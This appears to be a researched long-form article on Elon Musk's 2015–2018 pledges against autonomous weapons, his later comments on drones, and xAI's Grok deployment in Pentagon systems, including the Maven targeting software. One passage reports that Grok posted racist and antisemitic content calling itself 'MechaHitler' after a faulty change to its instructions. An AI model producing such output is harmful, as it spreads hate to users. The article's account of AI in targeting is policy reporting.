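# Elon Musk on autonomous weapons, from the 2015 open letter to xAI's Pentagon contracts

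## What did Musk sign between 2015 and 2018?

Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, signed three public texts between 2015 and 2018 against autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He called on others to act in the first two and made a promise about his own conduct in the third. The signatures matter again because his companies now work with the Pentagon, the US defence department. His AI company xAI has supplied Grok models to the Pentagon since July 2025. In February 2026 SpaceX and xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest to build autonomous drone swarms that take spoken orders, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The Decoder reported that the contest's later phases extend to finding targets and finally attacking them. In *SpaceX Angling for Military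 Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, Tangermann compared the contest with the texts from 2017 and 2018 and concluded that Musk now wants to build the killer drones he used to oppose, though whether that is fair depends a good deal on exactly what he signed.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The standard example is an armed quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, that searches for people who fit certain criteria and kills them. It comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the first text Musk signed. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones are not autonomous weapons in this sense, because humans make all the targeting decisions for them, even though a cruise missile may fly a long way by itself.

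People who work on the subject use the phrase "human in the loop" for weapons that are not autonomous, meaning that a person must approve each attack before it happens. A drone pilot who watches a video feed and decides whether to fire is in the loop. Conn (2018) explained in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that with an autonomous weapon, no person makes the final decision to authorise lethal force.

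The line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is less clear than the two examples suggest. Ryan Gariepy, the chief technology officer of the Canadian robot maker Clearpath Robotics and an opponent of these weapons, discussed this in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Gariepy asked what a person's authorisation of a system covers. It might be the release of one weapon, or the pursuit of a target for a set time. Gariepy also had not found any feature that makes a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous and that an outsider could easily check. Two drones could look identical from the outside even if only one of them waited for a person's approval.

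### The 2015 open letter

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, helped to organise the first letter. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, hosted it, verified the signatures and kept the list. The organisers presented the letter on 28 July 2015 in Buenos Aires, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main research meetings.

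The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' copy of the open letter (2015) gives a total of 20,171 signers, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers. Musk is among the notable names, with SpaceX, Tesla and the solar company SolarCity as his affiliations. Other signers include the physicist Stephen Hawking, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Much of the press attention went to Musk and the other celebrities, as Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) notes, although the organisers had built the letter around the researchers.

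The signers' main concern was whether a global race to build AI weapons would start. They thought one was virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons. They knew the usual arguments that a country that sends machines loses fewer soldiers, and that it may go to war more easily for the same reason, but they did not try to settle that dispute.

The signers predicted that such a race would make autonomous weapons the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the Soviet rifle that became common in wars all over the world. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons don't require expensive or hard-to-get raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. The signers expected them to reach the black market sooner or later, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords. They warned that machines that pick out people by set criteria are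 well suited to assassination, holding down a population, or killing the members of one ethnic group.

This argument would still apply if autonomous weapons were more accurate and more restrained in battle than human soldiers, because it is about who ends up owning them. Its weak point is that someone can accept every step and still reject a ban, on the grounds that rivals will build the weapons anyway. Mary-Anne Williams, an Australian roboticist who had signed the letter, came close to this view two years later. Williams told IEEE Spectrum that a ban would be very hard to enforce, and that it might stop countries such as Australia from developing defensive robots and leave them exposed to others who ignored it.

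The signers also compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in making chemical or biological weapons and supported the treaties against them. They argued that AI researchers should take the same position on AI weapons, partly because these weapons could set off a public backlash that would block the field's useful applications.

The signers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" leaves room for defensive systems, and the signers did not define "meaningful human control", so the ban's scope would depend largely on who drafted the treaty. They did not say who should enact the ban, though their comparison with chemical and biological weapons suggests they meant governments. They also made no promises about their own work. Their statement that most AI researchers have no interest in building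 AI weapons describes the profession, and an engineer could sign the letter and then join an arms company without breaking any commitment.

The letter's signers also predicted that deployment would be feasible, practically if not legally, "within years, not decades". That forecast has held up well. Eleven years later, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Reuters, 2026) described growing alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Those systems have varying degrees of autonomy, so the article doesn't prove that the man-hunting quadcopter is in regular service.

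### The 2017 letter to the United Nations

The second text was addressed to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. The treaty already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In December 2016 its member states agreed to begin formal discussions on autonomous weapons and set up a group of government experts. The group was due to hold its first meeting on 21 August 2017, but the UN cancelled it because a few states had not paid their contributions. Walsh complained to IEEE Spectrum that the issue had stalled for lack of a few hundred thousand dollars.

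Walsh released the new letter at that year's AI conference in Melbourne, on the day originally scheduled for the UN meeting. The signers were 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries. Walsh wanted to show that the industry shared the concerns of the researchers who had signed in 2015, and to put some pressure on the UN talks. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) lists Musk as founder of SpaceX and co-founder of Tesla, with signers ordered by country and then mostly by surname.

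The founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others might repurpose their companies' technology for weapons. They repeated some of the 2015 letter, including its warning of a third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Their two new points were that autonomous weapons would permit war on a larger scale than ever and at speeds humans cannot follow, and that hackers could make a weapon act against the wishes of the people who deployed it.

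Their request was milder than most of the coverage suggested. They asked the states in the CCW to work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and avoid the technology's destabilising effects, and ended by imploring them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The word "ban" does not appear in the letter. It comes from the press release, which Walsh's university wrote and the Future of Life Institute ran on its site as *Killer robots* (2017). In it, the university announced that the founders were urging the UN to ban the weapons' use internationally. Morris (2017) noted that the letter was "more circumspect" than the release, though the article's headline was *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*.

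The organisers did want a ban, as Walsh told IEEE Spectrum and Gariepy, the first signatory, said in the press release. They may have chosen softer words to attract more founders or to avoid telling diplomats how to do their job, but neither Walsh nor Gariepy explained the choice. The difference matters little for Musk's own record, because he had signed an explicit call for a ban in 2015. It is still wrong to quote the 2017 letter as Musk demanding one.

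The press also overstated Musk's role. The record supports calling him the most famous signer, but not the leader. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) is a typical headline. The Washington Times (2017) more accurately described him as joining the group. Walsh was a key organiser, released the letter and took the names of companies that wanted to be added. Musk came first in the press release's selection of well-known signers, which probably explains the headlines, but the university gave him no role beyond signing.

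The serious objections to a ban at the time were mostly practical. Autonomous weapons share much of their technology with delivery drones and self-driving cars, so a ban on the technology would be far too broad, while a ban on the weapons alone would be hard to verify. The IEEE Spectrum writer who interviewed Walsh and Gariepy was not convinced that a complete ban was right and preferred rules that make it possible to trace each attack to the person who authorised it. Gariepy also wanted such tracing, including for semi-autonomous weapons.

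### The 2018 pledge

On 18 July 2018, FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, announced the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge at the AI conference, held that year in Stockholm. Walsh was again a key organiser. Musk was among the signatories, who by Conn's count included more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) gave a moral reason before the strategic one. The signers agreed that people should never let a machine decide to take a human life, because someone else, or no one, would then be culpable for the death. The strategic reason was again instability. Killing people normally takes effort and puts the killer at some risk, and others can often work out who did it. Autonomous weapons remove much of that effort, risk and traceability, which makes them attractive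 instruments of oppression, especially when combined with surveillance data. The signers added that a single group acting alone could too easily start an arms race that the world had no tools to manage.

The signers asked governments for strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons, much as before. Because these did not yet exist, they pledged to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. According to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), this was the first time the people involved in such letters had pledged individually not to develop the technology.

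This broad pledge covers four activities, from development to use, and rules out support as well as participation. The signers did not define "support", which could mean anything from investing in a drone company to selling it office software. The pledge omits the word "offensive", which the 2015 letter used, so it also covers defensive weapons that kill people without a human decision. People sometimes cite exceptions for drones under human control and for systems that only shoot down other weapons. These exceptions come from Conn's press release. Both follow fairly naturally from the words "lethal" and "autonomous", but they are FLI's explanation and not part of what Musk signed.

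The signers also said they were making the promise because the laws do not exist. It's natural to read it as a stopgap by private people until states act, though the signers did not say it would lapse once a treaty came into force, and they set no end date or procedure for withdrawing. They appointed no one to check compliance, so a signer who breaks the pledge risks only embarrassment.

Musk seems to have signed the 2018 pledge only as an individual. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) lists him among the individuals, as an entrepreneur, and neither it nor FLI's announcement names Tesla or SpaceX among the organisations. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because both lists name the same six organisations out of more than 160. xAI did not exist yet. Tesla also did not join a separate, weaker commitment in 2022, in which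 several robot makers opposed the weaponisation of robots by private citizens and companies but accepted existing military and police uses. Fortune (2022) reported this a week after Musk had shown a prototype of Tesla's humanoid robot. FLI now counts 5,218 signatures on the 2018 pledge, but it is unconfirmed whether Musk's is still among them.

The companies that made most of the US military's drones did not sign the pledge, including Northrop Grumman, Boeing, General Atomics and Textron, which together had 66 percent of the market. The Outline called this the pledge's main problem. Musk's defence business in 2018 was in rockets and satellites. As far as anyone knows, he gave up no contract by signing, so his signature is better evidence of what he believed then than of what work he would later turn down.

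Musk had closer ties to FLI than most signers. Meyer (2018), in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*, described him as an adviser on the institute's board, alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda. Huddleston (2015), in *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons*, reported that by the time of the first letter he had also given millions of dollars for work on safe AI, but did not name the recipient. These ties don't make him an author of the pledge, but it is hard to argue that he signed without knowing the group or what it stood for.

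### Where the request to governments stands

Governments have moved slowly. When the founders wrote in 2017, 19 of the states in the CCW had called for an outright ban. By April 2018 about 26 countries, including China, supported some type of ban, and FLI's pledge page now lists 30. In 2021 the CCW declined to adopt a ban. In September 2026 FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments and the Red Cross, where ministers and UN officials called for talks on a binding treaty to begin that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

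They got part of what they wanted on 21 November 2026, when the 128 states in the CCW agreed, after a week of meetings in Geneva, to start developing international rules within two years. The states left open whether the rules will be binding. Reuters reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some states would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "elaborate", as its president explained in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

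The treaty that Musk and the others asked for does not exist, so the reason they gave in 2018 for binding themselves still applies. It may apply for a long time because the CCW works by consensus, which lets any one of its 128 members block a text. Some observers and former military officials already say states should be ready to take the matter to another forum.

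## What has Musk said about drones and autonomous weapons since then?

Since signing the 2018 pledge, Musk has spoken publicly about military drones several times and has predicted more than once that autonomous drones will dominate war. A prediction alone is consistent with the pledge, since a person can predict a weapon and dread it, as the signers of the 2015 letter did. It would matter more if he wanted such weapons built, or if he no longer objected to a machine deciding whom to kill. His remarks often mix what he expects, what he wants and who he thinks should decide, so it helps to take them in date order and separate the three.

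### The 2020 symposium

On 28 February 2020, Musk spoke at the Air Warfare Symposium in Florida, a yearly meeting of the US Air Force and its suppliers. Lieutenant General John Thompson, who commanded the Air Force's space and missile centre, interviewed him on stage, mostly about rockets. Musk then said that "the fighter jet era has passed" and that the future was "locally autonomous drone warfare". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘The Fighter Jet Era Has Passed’* (2020) reports that the audience fell silent for a moment, then murmured, and that the Air Force's chief of staff leaned forward in the front row.

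Musk was careful to call this a forecast. In the fullest account, TWZ's *Elon Musk Says Era Of Fighter Jet Is Over*, he said "It's not I want the future to be this", and that he could hardly believe he was saying it, because it was dangerous. He also said that drones would be autonomous locally, but that "we still want to retain the authority to damage or destroy" anything that isn't itself an autonomous drone, and that a person should hold that authority.

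On stage that day, Musk also said that the F-35, the stealth fighter Lockheed Martin builds for the US and its allies, should have a competitor. He later told a reporter on Twitter that he meant a drone fighter "remote controlled by a human, but with its maneuvers augmented by autonomy".

All of this is compatible with the 2018 pledge. Under Musk's condition, drones could fight each other freely, but a person would have to authorise an attack on a soldier, a tank or a crewed aircraft. Drones that only shoot down other drones fall under the exception in FLI's press release. The compatibility is least clear on Gariepy's question of what a person's authorisation covers. A general who clears a swarm to attack everything in a valley has kept the authority in some sense. Musk didn't say whether that would be enough, and four years later he described something quite close to it.

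### West Point, August 2024

Musk's most revealing known statement on drones and autonomous weapons is an interview with Brigadier General Shane Reeves, the dean of the US Military Academy at West Point, before an audience of cadets and staff. The Bangkok Post's *Elon Musk calls drones, AI the future of war* dates the interview to 16 August 2024. The academy released the recording the following February as *The Future of Technology in Warfare with Mr. Elon Musk* (2025).

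Musk told Reeves that AI and drones would decide any war between major powers. "When you're making military drones, you are making Terminators," he said, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He thought armies would be "somewhat forced" to put the AI on the drone itself, because distant AI can't control it as well. He said the drone would then be completely autonomous, though he hoped within certain parameters, and that "you give it the okay in a particular arena, and it goes." In a later example, which Defence Connect's *Drones in, humans out* also quoted, someone tells the drone which equipment to destroy and sends it into an area, where it recognises the equipment and destroys it.

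That drone is an autonomous weapon because it picks and attacks individual targets itself once a person has approved the area. The targets in Musk's example are equipment, which makes it sound a little less severe, but tanks and trucks usually have people in them. In 2020 he wanted a person to keep the authority to attack anything except another drone, but the person in his 2024 description may never see the target.

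Musk worried aloud about the "existential risk" of combining AI with drones, and said people should try to minimise the "Terminator risk". He expected more restraint in regional wars than in larger ones, where countries would start using things they really wouldn't want to deploy. When Reeves asked about the legal and ethical debate over killer robots, Musk replied that there would be only drones at the front, that "any humans caught in the crossfire are going to get killed", and that military operations were just going to take place this way. Reeves had asked what people should be willing to do, but Musk answered with a prediction and didn't mention a ban or the pledge.

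Asked in the same interview how the United States should use technology for its defence, Musk said it probably needed to invest in drones, and that its main problem was the rate of production. He reasoned that the outcome of a drone battle depends on how many drones each side has, multiplied by its kill ratio, the number of enemy drones each one destroys before it is lost. A side with a two-to-one kill ratio is therefore still in trouble if the enemy has four times as many drones.

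Musk never said that these drones should choose their own targets. But he had just said that military drones will more or less have to be autonomous, so wanting the country to mass-produce them comes close to recommending autonomous weapons. He may instead have wanted remotely controlled drones now and expected autonomous ones later. When Reeves asked whether communication between the human and the drone still mattered, Musk said yes, though he distinguished the present from how things would be in ten years.

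Reeves also asked how Musk would answer people in industry who refuse to work on technology the military could use. The pledge's signers had made a narrower refusal, limited to autonomous weapons. Musk said he was "very pro-military, just to be clear", and moved on to how quickly American factories would switch to arms production in a big war.

### The F-35 posts of November 2024

Three months later Musk was co-head of the Department of Government Efficiency, which was set up to advise President-elect Donald Trump on cutting spending. On 24 November he reposted a video of drones flying in elaborate formations and wrote, "Meanwhile, some idiots are still building manned fighter jets like the F-35." On 25 November he wrote that the F-35's requirements had been wrong from the start, because the aircraft had to be too many things to too many people. He added that crewed fighters were "obsolete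 in the age of drones anyway" and would "just get pilots killed". *Elon Musk fires more shots at manned fighter jets* (Ma, 2024) collected these posts.

These posts are about whether a pilot sits in the aircraft. They don't address who selects the target or decides to fire, so they don't in themselves reverse the pledge. The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, for instance, has no pilot on board, but the pledge doesn't cover it because people control it remotely. In another post from the same days, quoted in Sandboxx News' *Is Elon Musk right saying that fighter jets have become obsolete?*, Musk argued that a reusable drone can carry missiles and bombs "without all the overhead of a human pilot". This argument about cost applies equally to a drone that a person controls from the ground.

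The video makes things slightly less clear. Nobody can steer hundreds of drones by hand, so a swarm needs software that lets the drones coordinate their own flight. But that software doesn't have to choose whom to kill, and Musk didn't say he wanted software that does. The West Point interview is much better evidence than the posts that his views have changed.

### How the forecast has held up

The reaction in 2024 was mostly about aircraft, and most of the experts thought Musk was wrong. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that pilots keep calling the F-35 the fighter they want to take to war. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, responded in *Elon Musk Says Human-Piloted Fighter Jets like the F-35 Are Obsolete* (Pickrell, Epstein and Jankowicz, 2024). She said most of the drones the Pentagon was buying were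 deliberately cheap so that it could have a lot of them, and that cheap drones lack the range, payload and survivability of a large jet. Sandboxx News wrote that someone would have to launch small quadcopters like the ones in Musk's video within 20 to 30 miles of the target, and that an aircraft that could get them there might as well fire a missile from more than 100 miles away.

Mauro Gilli, a researcher at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, argued in AFP's *Trump ally Musk calls for US to replace fighter jets with drones* (2024) that a bigger, reusable drone that did the F-35's job would also be expensive. It would need the software and electronics that, more than the pilot, make the F-35 expensive.

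Critics also said that autonomy was immature. The Mitchell Institute, a think tank affiliated with the association that ran the 2020 symposium, answered Musk's speech within days with *Sorry, Elon, fighter pilots will fly and fight for a long time*. Its executive director, Doug Birkey, warned that year against confusing "the distant promise of autonomy" with the threats of the present. General Mike Holmes, who was in charge of the Air Force's fighters, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI did well at games where it had complete information, but that people still had a role where information was incomplete. But he also wondered whether to replace some old F-16s with "something else, like Elon talked about".

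This second objection has weakened the most, because AI is far better now than in 2020 or 2024. Even Sandboxx News conceded that the technology would eventually be good enough. Pettyjohn's and Gilli's points have weakened less because they don't depend on how good the software is. A drone with the same range, weapons and sensors as an F-35 will be large and expensive whether a person or software flies it.

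The best evidence for Musk's views comes from Ukraine, which he called "a drone war already" at West Point. *Musk Pentagon weapons plan* (Bauernebel, 2026) cites a Reuters estimate that drones now account for about 70 percent of Russian battlefield casualties. This supports his prediction that the front line would become too dangerous for people. It is much weaker evidence about fighter jets, because the figure covers all battlefield casualties. The war fits poorly with Musk's claim that Ukraine proves air defences shoot jets down easily. Sandboxx News pointed out that Ukraine was still regularly flying old Soviet-designed fighters in combat almost three years after the invasion.

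The 70 percent figure also doesn't show that the drones were autonomous. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said at a conference in May 2025 that he had assumed a drone able to find its target with AI and hit it would be good enough for Ukraine (Milken Institute, 2025). It wasn't, partly because targets move and the targeting was imperfect, and partly because people wanted to see what they were doing. Ukrainian units also competed for points and had to show proof of each kill. Some of the weapons in use in Ukraine have since become more autonomous.

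American policy has moved in Musk's direction, but the military still plans to use pilots. In late 2024 the Pentagon still planned to buy about 2,400 F-35s, some of which could fly until 2088. It had also awarded contracts for "collaborative combat aircraft", drones that fly as wingmen to crewed fighters. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, and Bauernebel reported that he wanted enormous numbers of cheap drones. Musk was right, and fairly early, about how much drones would matter. His claim in 2020 that the age of the fighter jet had passed was wrong, or at least decades too soon. Arthur Holland Michel, who studied drones at Bard College, came closer that year when he predicted a mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together.

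### The Anthropic dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over almost exactly what Musk had promised in 2018. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to cancel the company's contract. Sam Altman of OpenAI, a fierce rival of Anthropic, suggested that most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines.

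Musk sided with the administration, though none of the remarks cited here is about weapons. On 27 February he wrote on X that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). He was reacting to an old version of Claude's guiding principles that encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Earlier that week he had called the company "MisAnthropic" and accused it of stealing training data (The Morung Express, *Musk lashes out at Anthropic as Pentagon summons AI company CEO*).

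It would be wrong to quote Musk as arguing for autonomous weapons in this dispute. The Pentagon's spokesman had denied wanting AI for weapons "that operate without human involvement", so Musk may have thought the point was moot. He also had a commercial interest, because xAI competes with Anthropic for the same military work. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) cites a source who said xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. Still, Musk attacked Anthropic while it was risking its business over a limit very close to the one he had signed up to, and he said nothing in favour of the limit.

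### Testimony in the OpenAI trial

Two months later Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015 and accuses of betraying its non-profit mission. He told the court that AI "could kill us all" and that nobody wanted a "Terminator" outcome. The Intercept's *Musk Warns of Killer AI* (2026) criticised him for warning about a future catastrophe while passing over the military AI that was already helping to kill people, some of it sold by companies like his own. This is a little unfair, because a witness in a case about OpenAI's structure has to answer the lawyers' questions. But the testimony does fit a pattern in which Musk now talks more about machines escaping human control, whereas the 2018 signers were mainly worried about people using machines to kill. At West Point he had used "Terminators" to mean drones that armies build on purpose, while in court he used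 the word for AI that turns on everyone.

On 30 April 2026, a lawyer asked Musk whether the "AI enabled robot army" mentioned earlier in the trial was military. "No, we do not make any weapons," he said, according to The Verge's *Elon Musk’s robot army definitely will not kill you*. He was talking about robots, so "we" may mean only the company that makes them. The claim would be harder to defend if it covered all his companies, because SpaceX and xAI had entered the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest by February.

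### Has he withdrawn or explained his signatures?

Musk has made no known public statement withdrawing, qualifying or explaining any of his three signatures, though he posts so much that a short reply on X could easily have gone unreported.

Musk has had good opportunities to explain his position. When Bloomberg revealed the drone-swarm entry in February 2026, it called the move a "potentially controversial departure" for him and recalled his opposition to "new tools for killing people", a phrase from the 2015 letter. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. In September, Musk became co-director of Project Meridian, the Pentagon's study of future weapons. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) quotes Hegseth on the study's purpose but does not quote Musk. *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the study's public report is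 due by 28 January 2027. The study covers autonomy, so the report may show which decisions Musk now thinks a person should still have to make.

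## What has xAI supplied to the Pentagon, and how has Grok been used?

xAI has supplied the Pentagon with Grok, its family of language models, first under a contract of July 2025 and later on networks that carry secret material. By June 2026 Grok was running inside the Maven Smart System, the software on which the US military finds targets and plans strikes, and a senior Pentagon official had credited it in court with helping the war against Iran. What Grok actually did in that war is much less clear than the headlines suggested.

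### The July 2025 contract

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the four companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" for national security missions. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps instead of just answering a question. Doug Matty, then head of the CDAO, said the tools would serve warfighting, intelligence and office systems. The Pentagon did not name the missions, but it had previously said it wanted AI for work such as intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection.

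The Pentagon can spend up to $200 million under each contract, and a company earns money only as the Pentagon orders work from it. SecureWorld (2026) describes the awards as prototype contracts, which pay for trying something out. None of the coverage cited here gives the amount xAI has received.

xAI used the occasion to announce Grok for Government, its line of products for US public bodies. It offered them its commercial models, custom models for national security work, and support in classified environments. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, added a licence that let any agency use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. At that price xAI was clearly after users and not revenue.

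The choice of xAI drew immediate objections. About a week before the award, an update had caused Grok to post racist and antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a faulty change to Grok's instructions. The Pentagon told NBC News that several leading models had produced questionable outputs and that the episode was not enough to disqualify xAI.

The other objection was about Musk's ties to the government. He had spent the first months of 2025 in the White House cutting federal spending. The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk’s xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access* says the administration has never publicly addressed the overlap between that job and his ownership of xAI. A former Pentagon employee told NBC News that xAI had been a late addition to the group. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how xAI had won the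 contract and whether Musk had benefited improperly from his access to government.

These are fair questions, but no one has produced direct evidence that Musk steered the award. Three of xAI's rivals received awards with the same ceiling on the same day. Simple favouritism is also less convincing because Musk had fallen out with President Trump that summer, and Trump had threatened to cancel contracts with Musk's companies.

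### Grok on the Pentagon's networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its more than three million staff can use commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. On 22 December it announced an agreement to add Grok in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. The Pentagon promised a first deployment in early 2026 and live information from Musk's social network X, which it called a "decisive information advantage". In January, Hegseth said at a SpaceX site in Texas that Grok would soon run on classified as well as unclassified networks.

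On 23 February 2026 a defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to let the military use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then Anthropic's Claude had been the only model on the networks where the military does its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations.

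Grok reached GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's ChatGPT and months after the target date. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, presented it as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". Starshield is SpaceX's brand for government customers, and SpaceX had bought xAI in February.

The GenAI.mil version is for office work. The Pentagon cleared it for Impact Level 5, which Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes as the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Staff can choose faster or slower reasoning modes, and can save and reuse "playbooks". The Pentagon's two examples of its use are market research by people who buy equipment and supply-chain management by logistics staff. GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by then, but that number covers the whole platform over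 nine months and doesn't show how many of them use Grok.

The Pentagon uses Grok in at least two different ways. A clerk who asks it to compare suppliers and an analyst who asks it about a target in Iran are using the same family of models, but only the analyst's use has much to do with weapons.

### What xAI agreed to

xAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had refused over surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Axios reported. This rests on officials and unnamed sources, since xAI did not respond to requests for comment, but several months of later coverage have not contradicted it.

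No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so a company that agrees to all lawful uses has not ruled them out. It has left that decision to the Pentagon and to the laws and policies in force at the time. That doesn't mean the Pentagon has used Grok in such a weapon or plans to.

Musk could have asked for stricter terms. On 28 February OpenAI announced its own classified agreement with a list of red lines, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* explains that OpenAI also relies on a technical limit: its models run only in the cloud, which OpenAI argues keeps them out of weapons that must work on their own at the front. xAI is not known to have sought any such limits.

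The difference between the two companies may be smaller than it looks. Days before OpenAI's announcement, officials insisted to Axios that OpenAI and Google would also have to accept "all lawful purposes". If OpenAI's contract contains those words too, it is hard to know how much its red lines matter. But OpenAI has at least stated its limit on autonomous weapons publicly, so others can hold the company to it.

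In response to Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation the following month. The dispute created an opening on the classified networks for xAI and other companies.

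### How the Maven Smart System works

The gap was largest in the Maven Smart System. Maven is decision-support software, which gathers data and proposes targets or plans but leaves the decision to a person. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to the military. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

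In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources, including drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models search the images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, such as vehicles, and analysts then check these labels. Before Maven, analysts often had to move information between eight or nine separate systems, and Project Maven's founding director said they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data.

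Once a user selects a target, Maven lists the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and the time each would need. The user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen, then watches the result through drones or satellites. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a person confirms what the object is, chooses how to attack it and gives the order.

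Language models like Grok and Claude are a later addition. They read and write text, but don't find the vehicle in the drone video or guide the missile. An analyst can ask them questions in plain English. Fortune (2026) describes the usual method with the example of an analyst who wants the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. Before the model answers, the system searches a secure library of classified reports, indexed by meaning as well as keyword, so the answer doesn't depend only on what the model learned in training.

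A former technology chief for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency said that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. They can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and suggest courses of action. Suggesting courses of action is the use closest to the decision to kill, because a suggested plan can shape what the person approves. An anonymous official at the same agency claimed that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

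Speed makes the human role hard to judge. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but the exercises are better evidence for the speed than for the rigour. A person would count as making the decision whether they checked each target carefully or clicked through a list.

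### The Stanley declaration

The public learned of Grok's place in Maven from a lawsuit about air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which power the data centres behind Grok. The NAACP says xAI runs the turbines without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires, and wants the court to shut them down until xAI has those permits. xAI says the turbines are temporary and don't need permits. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, and attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, who now leads the CDAO.

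Stanley, whose office has overseen Maven since the spring, swore that Grok was one of only three models suitable for critical operations on both the Secret and Top Secret networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The military's version is the "Grok Gov Model", which he called one of the "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, as quoted by Common Dreams. He wrote that it was deployed in Maven for missions "including targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment" (quoted in C4ISRNet, 2026).

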